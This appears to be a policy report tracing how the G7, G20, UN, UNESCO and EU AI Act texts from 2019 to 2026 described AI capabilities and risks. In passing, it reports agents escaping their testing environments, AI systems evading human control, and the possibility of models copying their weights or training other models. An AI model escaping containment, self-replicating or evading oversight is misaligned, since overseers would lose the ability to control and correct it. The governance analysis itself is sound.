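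| Health and safety | Tool use, control of physical systems, interference with critical infrastructure | No "unreasonable safety risk" |
| Self-replication | Models "making copies of themselves" or training other models | None |
| Harm to society, individuals and communities | Bias, discrimination, breaches of privacy law | Bias and privacy, both named |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights | Disinformation, harm to privacy | "implications for democracy" |
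| Chain reaction | One event harming a whole city, community or field of activity | None |

The G7 said that a model could lower the barriers for people, including those who don't work for a state, to develop, design, acquire or use a weapon. A model could do this by explaining published science well and correcting mistakes, and the G7's wording does not imply that AI would invent new weapons. The G7 treated the effect as real by asking developers to study "the ways in which" systems can lower barriers. It did not estimate how much a model helps compared with a textbook or a search engine, which is the main point in dispute about this risk.

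The cyber item has the same structure and lists three steps: finding a vulnerability, exploiting it and using it in an operation. It is the only item that includes a justification for the capability. The G7 noted that such abilities also have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system", because a company that wants to repair its software needs to find the same flaws as an attacker. The 2019 phrase "digital security" is only a partial counterpart, because the G20 listed it as one of the risks related to AI systems without saying whether AI would be used in attacks or be their target.

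The code's health and safety item shows how much the G7's picture of AI had changed. In 2019, governments wanted systems to work properly and not cause unreasonable harm, the same things they would ask of a lift or a car. The code also covers "system interaction and tool use", meaning what happens when a model operates other software or equipment. A model connected to a power grid's control software might interfere with the grid, which a chatbot that only produces text cannot do.

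The G7's item on self-replication covers two different abilities in one short line. To copy itself, a model would have to get its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto another computer and run them there. To train other models, it would have to do the work of an AI developer. Both could lead to new systems that no person had decided to create. The G7 did not say how close either ability was. The Alignment Research Center, an American group that tested GPT-4 before its release, had found it ineffective at replicating on its own, so the G7 was naming a possible future ability. The part about training other models is still relevant, since METR's update of November 2026 is about models' growing ability to do AI research.

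The code's items on bias, privacy and democracy continue the concerns of 2019. The only real addition is the "facilitation of disinformation", where the G7 at Biarritz had mentioned only "implications for democracy". The G7 added this six months before the OECD added false information to its own principles.

The chain-reaction item is the hardest to interpret because it refers to "a particular event" without saying what AI has to do with it. The event could be a flaw that spreads through many connected systems, or an accident at one plant that shuts down a city. The G7 did set a rough upper limit on the harm, at an entire city, community or "domain activity". *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, an article in the Australian trade magazine Information Age, interprets the code's lines on self-replication and weapons as tacit support for the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence.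 That goes too far, because the largest harm in the code is well short of extinction. Governments used stronger language two days after the code in the Bletchley Declaration, which raised the possibility of catastrophic harm.

The code is voluntary, and organisations that sign up only "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks "as appropriate". It asks for internal and independent testing at several points before and after release, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The G7 also asked organisations not to develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but didn't say how large a risk is substantial.

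Other actions also rest on assumptions about capabilities. Developers should share information on "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities", which makes sense only if a company can discover that its model does something nobody planned. They should also protect model weights from theft, because a thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The 2019 principles asked for systems that "function appropriately" but had no equivalent of either request.

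### The G20 at New Delhi and Rio

G20 leaders met in New Delhi on 9 September 2023, two days after the G7 ministers published their draft. The host, Prime Minister Narendra Modi, wanted to go beyond the 2019 principles. "Today, we need to take one step further," he told the summit, according to Coinspeaker's *G20 Summit 2023* (2023). He proposed a framework for responsible, human-centred AI governance.

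In the AI section of the New Delhi declaration, the G20 leaders reaffirmed their commitment to the "G20 AI Principles (2019)" without amending them. They expected the rapid progress of AI to bring prosperity and a larger digital economy. They listed eleven matters that governments must address, including human rights, transparency, safety, human oversight, bias and privacy. The list closely follows the topics of the 2019 principles. The section does not mention generative AI, disinformation, weapons or cyber attacks.

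All seven G7 countries and the EU belong to the G20, and they agreed to both texts, two days apart. The G7 governments were still interested in these subjects, so the New Delhi wording shows only what the twenty members could agree on or wanted to raise.

The leaders also promised to hold further discussions on international AI governance. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that checks whether members keep their promises, gave all twenty members full marks on this one, including Russia and China. The promise was easy to keep because it required only more discussion.

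In 2024, under Brazil's presidency, the G20 began to name newer problems. Its digital ministers, meeting in Maceió in September, said that new technologies such as AI had "dramatically impacted the speed, scale, and reach of misinformation and disinformation" (G20, 2024). They suggested content authentication, which lets people check where a picture or text came from, as a way to identify AI-generated material. The G7 had asked developers for something similar a year earlier. The ministers reaffirmed the 2019 principles without changing them.

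G20 leaders also reused much of the New Delhi paragraph in Rio de Janeiro that November, with several edits. They now wanted "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, a phrase also used in the G7 code and in the title of a United Nations resolution that the ministers had cited in Maceió. They added data governance to the matters that governments must address. They replaced their support for regulation that "takes into account the risks" with support for an approach that "will limit risks". The section on AI also mentioned generative AI, which the New Delhi section had not. The mention came almost two years after ChatGPT's release, in a call for members to take advantage of its opportunities.

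The G20 leaders in Rio wrote more about who benefits from AI. They warned of growing digital divides within and between countries, called for help for developing countries, and devoted a paragraph to AI's effects on workers' rights and well-being. They did not mention weapons, cyber attacks or self-replication in the section on AI. By then the OECD had revised the principles that the G20 had copied. Governments that belong to the G20 and adhere to the OECD Recommendation, such as Brazil, Germany and Japan, therefore support two versions of the same text.

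### Why the G7 wrote new rules and the G20 did not

Part of the explanation is membership. The G7 is a group of allied democracies, and its ministers wrote of cooperating with "like-minded partners" and resisting foreign information manipulation. Russia and China, which G7 governments often accuse of such manipulation, would hardly have accepted language about it in a G20 text. The G20 had also already divided over digital policy in 2019. In *AI and the G20*, Stal (2024) recalls the controversy over the Osaka Track, a set of talks on data flows and digital trade that Japan launched at that year's summit, and names India and South Africa in connection with it.

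Membership doesn't explain everything, however. China, India and Brazil all signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in a forum devoted to AI safety, and it expressed particular concern about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The G20, by contrast, grew out of financial crises, and its leaders deal with AI in long declarations that also cover trade, debt, climate and health. In Rio, the section on AI came straight after one on reforming the World Trade Organization.

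The presidency also matters, because the country that holds it chooses what to push for. India chaired the G20 in 2023, Brazil in 2024 and South Africa in 2025. India's main digital project was digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for services such as identification and payments, and leaders in New Delhi welcomed a new G20 framework for it. Brazil's digital ministers discussed AI as a matter of inclusive development and reducing inequality. For a country with few AI developers, missing out on AI can look like a more pressing danger than a model that copies itself. The G7 includes the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, so its members had more reason and more power to write rules for developers.

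The G20 can write new principles when its members want them. At the Rio summit, leaders welcomed ten voluntary principles on the bioeconomy, the part of the economy that uses biological resources, in the first year of the G20's initiative on the subject. Slow procedure and the need for consensus therefore cannot fully explain the G20's silence on advanced AI, which was partly a choice of priorities.

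Leaving the 2019 principles unchanged is defensible. Like the OECD's originals, they are so general that more capable models don't make them wrong, and amending them would put existing commitments at risk. In 2019 China, Russia and Saudi Arabia agreed that everyone who develops or runs AI should respect "human rights and democratic values". Negotiators might not have secured that agreement again in 2023, a year and a half into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

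Detailed requests go out of date faster than principles, which is a reason to put them in a separate document, as the G7 did. It presented its code of conduct as a "living document" that builds on the OECD principles, and promised to review it as the technology changed. The G20 kept its general principles and did not add a detailed document. Under the G20 principles, developers should manage risks systematically, but the principles don't cover testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

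### Reporting and adoption, 2024 to 2026

The code had no way to check whether companies followed it. In March 2024 G7 ministers asked the OECD to develop one. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes how the OECD drafted a reporting framework with help from businesses, academics and civil society, then tested it from 9 July to 6 September. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including developers of advanced systems and firms that specialise in auditing AI.

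The framework opened on 7 February 2025. Organisations use it to report voluntarily on how they carry out the code's eleven actions. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, 17 organisations published the first reports that April. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese companies. Meta was not among them. Fayston Preparatory School also published a report, which shows how loosely organisations can interpret a code for developers of the most advanced AI. By 4 May 2026 the total had risen to only 25, although 66 countries and regions had joined a group of supporters that Japan set up.

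The first 20 submissions were hard to compare. The OECD's summary of them, *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, leads with the finding that companies' ways of identifying and evaluating risks are "as diverse as the areas of concern". If one company tests for help with biological weapons by questioning experts and another by running an automated quiz, a government cannot tell from their reports which model is more dangerous. The OECD also sees a cultural shift towards voluntary openness, but 20 organisations that volunteered are weak evidence of one.

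With the reporting framework, the G7 also left developers to describe AI capabilities. Developers know far more about their models than diplomats do and can update a report much faster than governments can renegotiate a declaration. But developers choose what to publish, and the G7 has not combined their reports into a shared account of what advanced AI can do.

G7 leaders' statements have shifted towards promoting AI adoption. At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" and launched an adoption roadmap that uses the Hiroshima process to "foster trust". G7 ministers meeting in Montréal that December valued the reporting framework for "facilitating user trust". The change of US government in January 2025 probably contributed to this shift, since the new administration put growth and competition ahead of safety rules.

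More specialised groups have kept up with the technology more closely. In September 2025, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which deals with cyber risks to the financial sector, named agentic AI alongside generative AI in a statement responding to the "rapid evolution" of these systems. An expert group with a narrow subject can keep up more easily than leaders, who have to agree on subjects ranging from wars to trade in a few days.

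Under France's presidency in 2026, G7 digital ministers welcomed a revised reporting framework. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities* reports that they also planned talks on making companies' risk assessments easier to compare, which addresses the main weakness of the first reports. Their other priorities included open AI models, adoption by small businesses, pressure on energy grids and children's safety online. In 2025, the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked for binding rules, including a duty to terminate AI systems that evade human control. Its timeline, which runs to spring 2026, records no such rule and no amendment to the 2023 code.

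In Rio, G20 leaders also looked forward to further talks in a high-level initiative or task force on AI and innovation under South Africa's presidency in 2025. In Maceió, G20 digital ministers had recorded South Africa's aims for that year, which were to bridge digital divides, promote equality and support development.

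## The United Nations from the 2019 digital cooperation panel to "Governing AI for Humanity"

Most of the world's governments had no part in the OECD, G7 and G20 texts. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN AI Advisory Body, 2024), a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General counted how many states had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the United Nations, among them the OECD and G20 principles and a G7 ministers' statement of 2023. Only the G7 members had joined all of them, and 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of Africa's 54.

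A UN text covers those governments too, but nearly two hundred states have to accept its wording. The UN partly avoided this difficulty by asking experts to write in their own names, and they were more specific about AI than the General Assembly has been.

### A proposal in 2020, an advisory body in 2023

Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018, with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma as chairs. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, the panel delivered *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, a report on digital technology in general. The panel wanted developers to design "autonomous intelligent systems" so that their decisions could be explained and humans would be accountable for them, and it wanted auditors to check AI against engineering and ethical standards. It also held that machines should not make life-and-death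 decisions. These recommendations assume that AI is software that makes decisions, and that the danger is people giving it too much authority. The OECD had much the same picture in 2019.

Guterres responded on 11 June 2020 with the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (United Nations, 2020). *Artificial Intelligence* (United Nations), a short summary of its AI chapter, says that AI brings "enormous benefits" but can "significantly compromise the safety and agency of users worldwide". Agency means people's ability to make their own choices. Software that ranks news or screens job applicants can reduce it without anyone noticing. Most of the problems Guterres wanted to fix were in governance. Developing countries had little say in global discussions, and many governments lacked expertise. OpenAI had published GPT-3 two weeks before the roadmap, almost certainly too late to affect the text.

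The Roadmap also proposed an advisory body on AI. Guterres wanted it to include member states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups, according to *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*, a notice from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The UN convened the body on 26 October 2023, more than three years later. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, gives both dates but doesn't explain the gap.

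Part of the delay looks administrative. In January 2021 Guterres appointed Fabrizio Hochschild as his envoy on technology, whose office was to carry out the Roadmap. The UN placed Hochschild on leave within days, and an acting head ran the office until June 2022, when Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, who later sat on the advisory body. The rest of the explanation is probably ChatGPT, though this is an inference from the dates. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, Guterres named AI governance as one of the areas where cooperation was urgent, in a policy brief called *A Global Digital Compact* (United Nations, 2023). The advisory body was set up five months later. If the inference is right, the UN saw the need for standing expert advice on AI well before ChatGPT but acted on it only once the public was paying attention.

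The body differed from the one Guterres had sketched. Its 39 members came from 33 countries, were chosen from over 2,000 nominations, and served in a personal capacity, according to *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* (United Nations). They therefore did not need government clearance for every phrase, as delegates do, and could work fast. They finished an interim report in under two months.

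### UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation

Meanwhile, UNESCO had produced the first global text on AI ethics. Its member states asked for one in November 2019, and a group of experts wrote the first version, dated 15 May 2020, in about six weeks, working online because of the pandemic. After a public consultation that summer, UNESCO sent a revised draft to governments in September. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records that 48 member states, about a quarter of the total, and two observers sent comments. Staff incorporated the comments in January and February 2021, and the member states adopted the text on 23 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release.

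The adopted text, published as the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (UNESCO, 2022), does not define AI, because any single definition "would need to change over time, in accordance with technological developments". It describes AI systems as systems that can process data and information in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour", which typically includes reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. It also gives an open-ended list of methods, including machine learning and search.

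This description is effectively a definition, and parts of it resemble the OECD's of 2019. Like the OECD, UNESCO's experts wrote that AI systems are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy, a phrase the OECD dropped in 2023. They named prediction and decision-making as outcomes and did not mention content, but these outcomes are only examples. The description still covers a chatbot that writes a tenant's letter about a broken boiler, because writing a letter resembles intelligent behaviour. UNESCO has not had to amend its wording to cover generative AI, whereas the OECD had to rewrite its definition after four years.

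However, the description has no clear boundary. People will disagree, for example, about whether a spreadsheet resembles intelligence when it processes data to forecast next month's sales. This does little harm in a voluntary text on ethics, but courts and regulators need a firmer boundary, which may be one reason lawmakers have borrowed the OECD's definition.

#### Human-like AI

*First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (UNESCO, 2020) noted that AI systems already did things "which previously only living beings could do". It added that in the long term such systems could challenge people's special sense of "experience and consciousness", but said "this is not yet the case".

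Governments adopted a different sentence 18 months later. It still puts the challenge "in the long term", but it replaces "consciousness" with "agency" and drops the reassurance at the end. That reassurance was a remark about the present that would have needed checking as the technology changed, which is also the reason UNESCO gives for not defining AI. Dropping it did not imply that such systems had arrived. The change to "agency" matters more, because anyone can watch a machine plan and act, while no accepted test shows whether one is conscious. On that reading the challenge came fairly soon, since companies were selling AI agents within about four years.

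In its clauses on health and well-being, UNESCO asks governments to ensure that users can easily tell whether they are dealing with a living being or with an AI system "imitating human or animal characteristics", and that they can refuse the AI system and ask for a human. It asks for guidelines on robots, among which it counts chatbots and companion robots. It also warns about AI that exploits people's cognitive biases, and calls for research into depression, social isolation and addiction linked to AI. In 2021 most chatbots were clumsy customer-service tools, and the clauses group them with toy robots and care robots. UNESCO seems to have expected a convincing imitation of a person to have a body. The request that users be able to recognise such an imitation applies just as well to the text in a browser window that came instead.

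UNESCO also raised several problems that other bodies took up only after ChatGPT. In 2021 it asked governments to assess how AI affects the owners of works "used to research, develop, train or implement AI applications", while the OECD added intellectual property to its principles in May 2024. UNESCO mentioned automated content generation two years before the OECD put "content" in its definition, and disinformation two and a half years before the OECD added false information to its principles.

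The most likely reason is UNESCO's remit, which covers education, science, culture and communication. Its drafters therefore asked what AI would do to journalists, artists, translators and schoolchildren, who work with text and images every day. An economic organisation thinking about credit scores and factories had less reason to ask. This does not show that UNESCO foresaw how good generative models would become, and UNESCO did not rank the concerns in the text or say when any of them would become pressing.

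### The Advisory Body's two reports

The experts whom Guterres convened in 2023 were willing to define AI. In a footnote to their interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023), they adopted the OECD's new definition, which the OECD's Council had approved only six weeks earlier. The UN body therefore used a definition agreed among rich countries, although it had been set up partly because those countries dominated the discussion.

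The final report has the same title and came out on 19 September 2024, according to *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* (2024), a news item from IISD, a research institute based in Canada. The two reports differ most in tone and in what they propose to measure.

| Subject | Interim report, December 2023 | Final report, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The OECD's, by reference | The OECD's, quoted in full |
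| Capabilities | "once hardly imaginable", emerging at an "unprecedented pace" | Some claims about AI in science "might be hyped", others "have been demonstrated" |
| How well people understand AI | Science at an early stage; behaviour of advanced systems not fully understood | Nobody understands AI's workings well enough to control its outputs fully or predict its evolution |
| Extreme outcomes | Uncontrollable AI, possibly an existential threat, appears among the risks | Some people consulted fear extinction; the members do not know which future is likelier |
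| Regular assessment | About every six months, on AI's future trajectory | Every year, on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties |

In the interim report, the members admit surprise at capabilities "once hardly imaginable" but do not say who had failed to imagine them. They were more careful in the final report, where they added a footnote asking experts in each field to assess claims about AI's benefits rigorously. They were also more concrete. Both reports cite software that predicts the structure of proteins, with over a million researchers using it in the first report and over two million in the second.

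The members also made a few testable predictions in the final report. They wrote that experts expected generative AI to have transformative effects "within this decade". They cited research, including work by the International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for work, that AI would assist workers more than displace them in the foreseeable future. To illustrate how AI might deepen isolation, they imagined that future systems might produce an endless feed of high-quality video suited to each viewer's tastes. Meta and OpenAI both launched feeds of AI-generated video in September 2025, a year after the report. The members had described such a feed only as a possibility and gave no date, so it was more a good guess than a forecast.

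The members wrote in both reports that trying to list every AI risk for all time would be "a fool's errand". They sorted risks by who or what could be harmed, from individuals and groups to the economy and the environment. This suits the UN because a ministry in a poor country can use the list without knowing how a model works. The list is less specific about which AI abilities would cause the harm. One entry under physical safety, for example, is AI's "interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems", whereas the G7 had specified that a model might make weapons easier to build.

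The treatment of extreme outcomes reflects what the members could agree on. They included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on extinction risk, and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist known for studying bias in training data. The final report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. In 2023 the members listed the existential threat among safety risks and noted disagreement over whether and how to assess it. In 2024 they raised extinction while discussing what institutions the world might need, but wrote that they would focus on near-term opportunities and risks "based on science and grounded in fact", which left the most disputed question about AI's future abilities outside the main analysis.

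It also affected the main institutional question. Guterres's terms of reference allowed for detailed recommendations on "a new international agency" for AI. The members did not recommend one yet, but wrote that this could change "if or when risks become more acute". They did not name a capability or incident that would meet this condition, so governments have no agreed point at which to reconsider.

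### The Risk Global Pulse Check

For its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), the advisory body commissioned a poll of experts called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. The UN calls it the "most comprehensive global horizon scanning exercise on AI risks to date" on its page for the report. The office of the envoy on technology ran the poll from 13 to 25 May 2024. Staff invited people from their own and the advisory body's networks, then kept adding others whom early respondents suggested, especially from regions often missing from discussions of AI. They received 348 answers from people of 68 countries.

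Staff asked respondents about the next 18 months, to about November 2025. Compared with the previous three months, 74% expected technical change, such as the release of new models, to accelerate, including 30% who expected it to accelerate substantially, while 21% expected no change and 5% a slowdown. On the adoption of AI by business and government, 89% expected acceleration and nobody expected a slowdown.

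The majority was probably right about technical change, since the speed-up Epoch AI found on several measures came with the first reasoning models, about four months after the poll. But the question was easy to get right, because it compared a year and a half with a single spring, and the answers didn't specify an amount of progress that anyone could check.

The other main question was how concerned respondents were that existing or new harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the same 18 months. 71% were concerned or very concerned, and half had grown more concerned in the previous three months. Staff then asked about 14 kinds of harm.

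| Harm from AI | Concerned or very concerned | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% | 51% |
| Use in armed conflict by states | 75% | 46% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 48% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% | 42% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | 67% | 38% |
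| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% | 33% |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 37% |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 61% | 29% |
| Wrong information in critical fields such as medicine | 58% | 32% |
| Environmental harm | 55% | 26% |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 54% | 27% |
| Harm to workers | 52% | 22% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 16% |
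| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | 38% | 11% |

Respondents worried most about what people would do with AI and least about what AI would do on its own. The two lowest-ranked items depend most on new capability, because a system has to act for itself before its unintended actions can do much damage. The advisory body noted that one in six of those very concerned about unintended harms expected agentic systems to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. That minority was right to focus on agents. Agents have since escaped from their testing environments, and the OECD has raised these escapes with policymakers. They happened after the 18 months the question covered, so the ranking may have been sensible for that period, but it is a poor guide to what came next.

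Respondents from outside the Western European and Others Group, a UN voting group that includes the United States, Canada, Australia and Israel, were more worried than those from inside it about 12 of the 14 harms. One of the widest gaps was on unintended autonomous actions (3.28 against 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5). Women were more worried than men about all 14 harms, above all about human rights violations and discrimination. Africans were the most worried overall and people from the Asia-Pacific region the least. People who had trained or developed AI were slightly less likely than others to expect faster technical change (71% against 76%) and more likely to expect faster adoption (94% against 87%).

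The advisory body drew the Pulse Check's sample from a network of contacts and did not claim that it represented all experts. It does not give the number of people invited, so the response rate can't be calculated. For a similar survey on AI's opportunities that August, staff invited over 1,000 people and got 121 answers. Half of the Pulse Check's respondents were nationals of countries in the Western group, and 57% lived in those countries. There were 72 Americans but only 14 Chinese, although China has the second-largest AI industry. Only 13 respondents came from Eastern Europe, too few to draw conclusions about the region.

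The advisory body calls all 348 respondents "AI experts", but 221 did not report technical experience training or developing AI. Many were specialists in law, ethics or policy, who are better placed to judge discrimination or surveillance than to judge how soon a model will act on its own.

The Pulse Check also measured worry, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a respondent could be very concerned about a harm with a 5% chance of happening. The opportunities survey came closer to forecasting. Staff asked respondents by when they thought AI was 50% likely to have a major impact on the economy, on science and on the UN's development goals. Answers to that kind of question can be scored later, but the advisory body did not ask it about the risks of AI.

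### The General Assembly and the scientific panel

While the advisory body was at work, the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The resolution concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and covers only non-military systems. In it, the Assembly took note of the advisory body's interim report and looked forward to the final one. A second resolution, which China proposed that summer, was about helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity.

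World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, three days after the advisory body published its final report. In the Compact's objective on AI, *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* (United Nations), they promised training programmes, access to open models, data and computing power, and cooperation among developing countries. The March resolution has the same priorities. The main difference is that in the Compact governments also agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, both of which were among the advisory body's seven recommendations.

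Neither text covers military AI. Leaders dealt with it in the Pact's separate chapter on peace and security, and governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years. This separation makes negotiation easier, since states that would block any text touching their armed forces can accept one on schools and hospitals. It also leaves the harm that came second in the Pulse Check out of the UN's main AI texts. The advisory body had been much blunter, writing that AI should not automate "kill decisions" and reporting that 120 member states supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

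The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, again for non-military matters only. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had drafted the first resolution two years earlier, voted against.

The panel must produce one summary report a year for the global dialogue, and the Assembly timed the first for the dialogue's meeting in Geneva in July 2026. It is less clear whether the panel must assess capabilities. The advisory body wanted an annual survey of "AI-related capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties", but governments asked in the Compact for assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities, and the Assembly kept to those three subjects in 2025. The panel can hardly judge risks without saying what AI can do, but it is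 not required to track abilities on a fixed set of measures from year to year. Like the International AI Safety Report that came out of the Bletchley summit, it reviews existing research and does not test models itself.

A yearly report on AI capabilities goes out of date quickly. METR estimates that the time horizon of leading models rose about 22-fold in the 25 months between GPT-4 and o3. At that rate, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of more than four, and a six-month-old figure by a factor of about two. The interim report suggested an assessment every six months, which would therefore have been considerably more useful on capabilities. Under the 2025 resolution, the panel's chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year, so delegates may hear of changes sooner, though in a discussion and without a full report.

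## The European Union's AI Act from the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

Regulators can fine companies that break the AI Act, whereas the UN resolutions are only recommendations. Lawmakers therefore had to settle which AI the rules covered, who had to follow them and what they required. This took more than three years, and the drafts show how lawmakers' picture of AI changed.

### Risk by intended purpose

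The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It allowed a list of high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the marking of exams, if the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) managed the risks, checked the training data, documented the system and tested it before sale. Chatbots and deepfakes needed little more than a notice telling people that AI was involved, and most other AI had no new duties.

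The category depended on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. EU law treats toys, lifts and medical devices in much the same way. This approach works well for a product with one use.

The Commission defined an AI system as software that could produce outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives" and was built with at least one technique from an annex. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. This definition covered much of ordinary statistics, and national governments later narrowed it to exclude more traditional kinds of software.

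The Commission wanted the power to update the annex without a new law, in case researchers invented new techniques. But the systems that upset the scheme used deep learning, which was in the annex from the start. Developers had begun to apply it at a larger scale. The Commission had also counted "content" among the outputs of AI two and a half years before the OECD did. It knew that AI could generate text and pictures, but mostly saw this as a reason to label them.

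The scheme broke down for general models used in tasks such as recruitment. A company that sells a program for ranking job applications can measure how well it ranks them, look for bias against women and write instructions for personnel departments. But an employer could also paste 200 CVs into a general language model and ask for the best ten. The applicants would face the same risk, though the model's developer never offered a recruitment tool. The developer could test the model for recruitment, but then it would also have to test it for credit scoring, exam marking and every other use on the list. If the duties fell instead on the employer, or on a small firm that built a recruitment product on top of the model, whoever had to carry them out would never have seen the training data.

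### The Council's drafts of 2021 and 2022

GPT-3 was almost a year old when the Commission published its proposal, but the proposal had no article on general purpose AI systems, and national governments soon noticed. In the Council of the EU, the country holding the six-month presidency redrafts a bill until the members agree. Slovenia wrote the first redraft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November 2021, which added an article on "general purpose AI systems". The presidency reasoned that such systems had no intended purpose, so selling one would not trigger any duties. Anyone who put one to a regulated use would become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

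This followed from the Commission's scheme and left the employer with the CVs in the position just described. It was not an oversight, since the same draft, written a year before ChatGPT's release, mentions "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the policy. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) summarises the French text of 13 May, which deleted the Slovenian article and gave some duties to providers of general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that this "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It had a point, since the text regulated these systems by their possible uses rather than their intended ones. The federation also warned that Europe could lose access to such systems, and asked for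 a study of how to divide responsibility among the companies involved.

The Council of the EU completed its position under the Czech presidency. According to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 18 November 2022 and sent it to ministers "without any changes". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the text on 6 December. The Council's position was therefore not a reaction to ChatGPT.

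The ministers' definition lists functions such as image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, question answering and translation, which reads more like a set of separate services than a description of one model that does them all. The ministers applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk use, but only after the Commission had worked out the details, which it would have 18 months to do. A provider would be exempt if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses, as long as it did this in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. A company with millions of users would nearly always have good reason to expect misuse, so the exemption would have led to constant disputes.

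### Parliament's foundation models and the December 2023 agreement

The European Parliament had planned its committee vote for early 2023 but did not hold it until May, so members finished their amendments with ChatGPT in mind. The full Parliament adopted the amendments on 14 June 2023.

Parliament borrowed Stanford's term "foundation model". Before releasing such a model, a developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and have independent experts help evaluate the model. Developers of generative models would also have to guard against illegal output and summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. These duties would have applied whether or not anyone used the model for recruitment or credit scoring, and regardless of how capable it was, so the developer of a modest model would have had much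 the same duties as the developer of GPT-4.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct in place of binding rules on foundation models. France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha were young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. In the last days of the talks, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) included a partial exemption for models whose developers publish the weights under an open licence. On the night of 8 December, negotiators agreed to place light duties on every general-purpose model and heavier ones only on the most capable. This probably made binding rules acceptable to governments that wanted to protect their own developers.

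| Date | Step | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft | Outside the law until someone gives the system a regulated use |
| May 2022 | French draft | Some duties if a high-risk use is possible |
| 18 November 2022 | Ambassadors approve the Council text | High-risk requirements, with details to follow |
| **30 November 2022** | **OpenAI releases ChatGPT** | |
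| June 2023 | Parliament's amendments | Duties for every foundation model |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Light duties for all, heavier ones above a level of capability |

The decision to regulate general-purpose AI came about six months before ChatGPT's release, but the idea that a model's abilities could be a risk in themselves, whatever its provider intended it for, came after the release.

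### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model here is the trained network, such as GPT-4, and a system is the product around it, such as ChatGPT. The definition is based on what the model can do, rather than on what its maker intended, as in the 2021 proposal. Lawmakers did not define "competently", but in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a rough test, which GPT-3 would pass. A model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text.

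Providers of general-purpose AI models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Open models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

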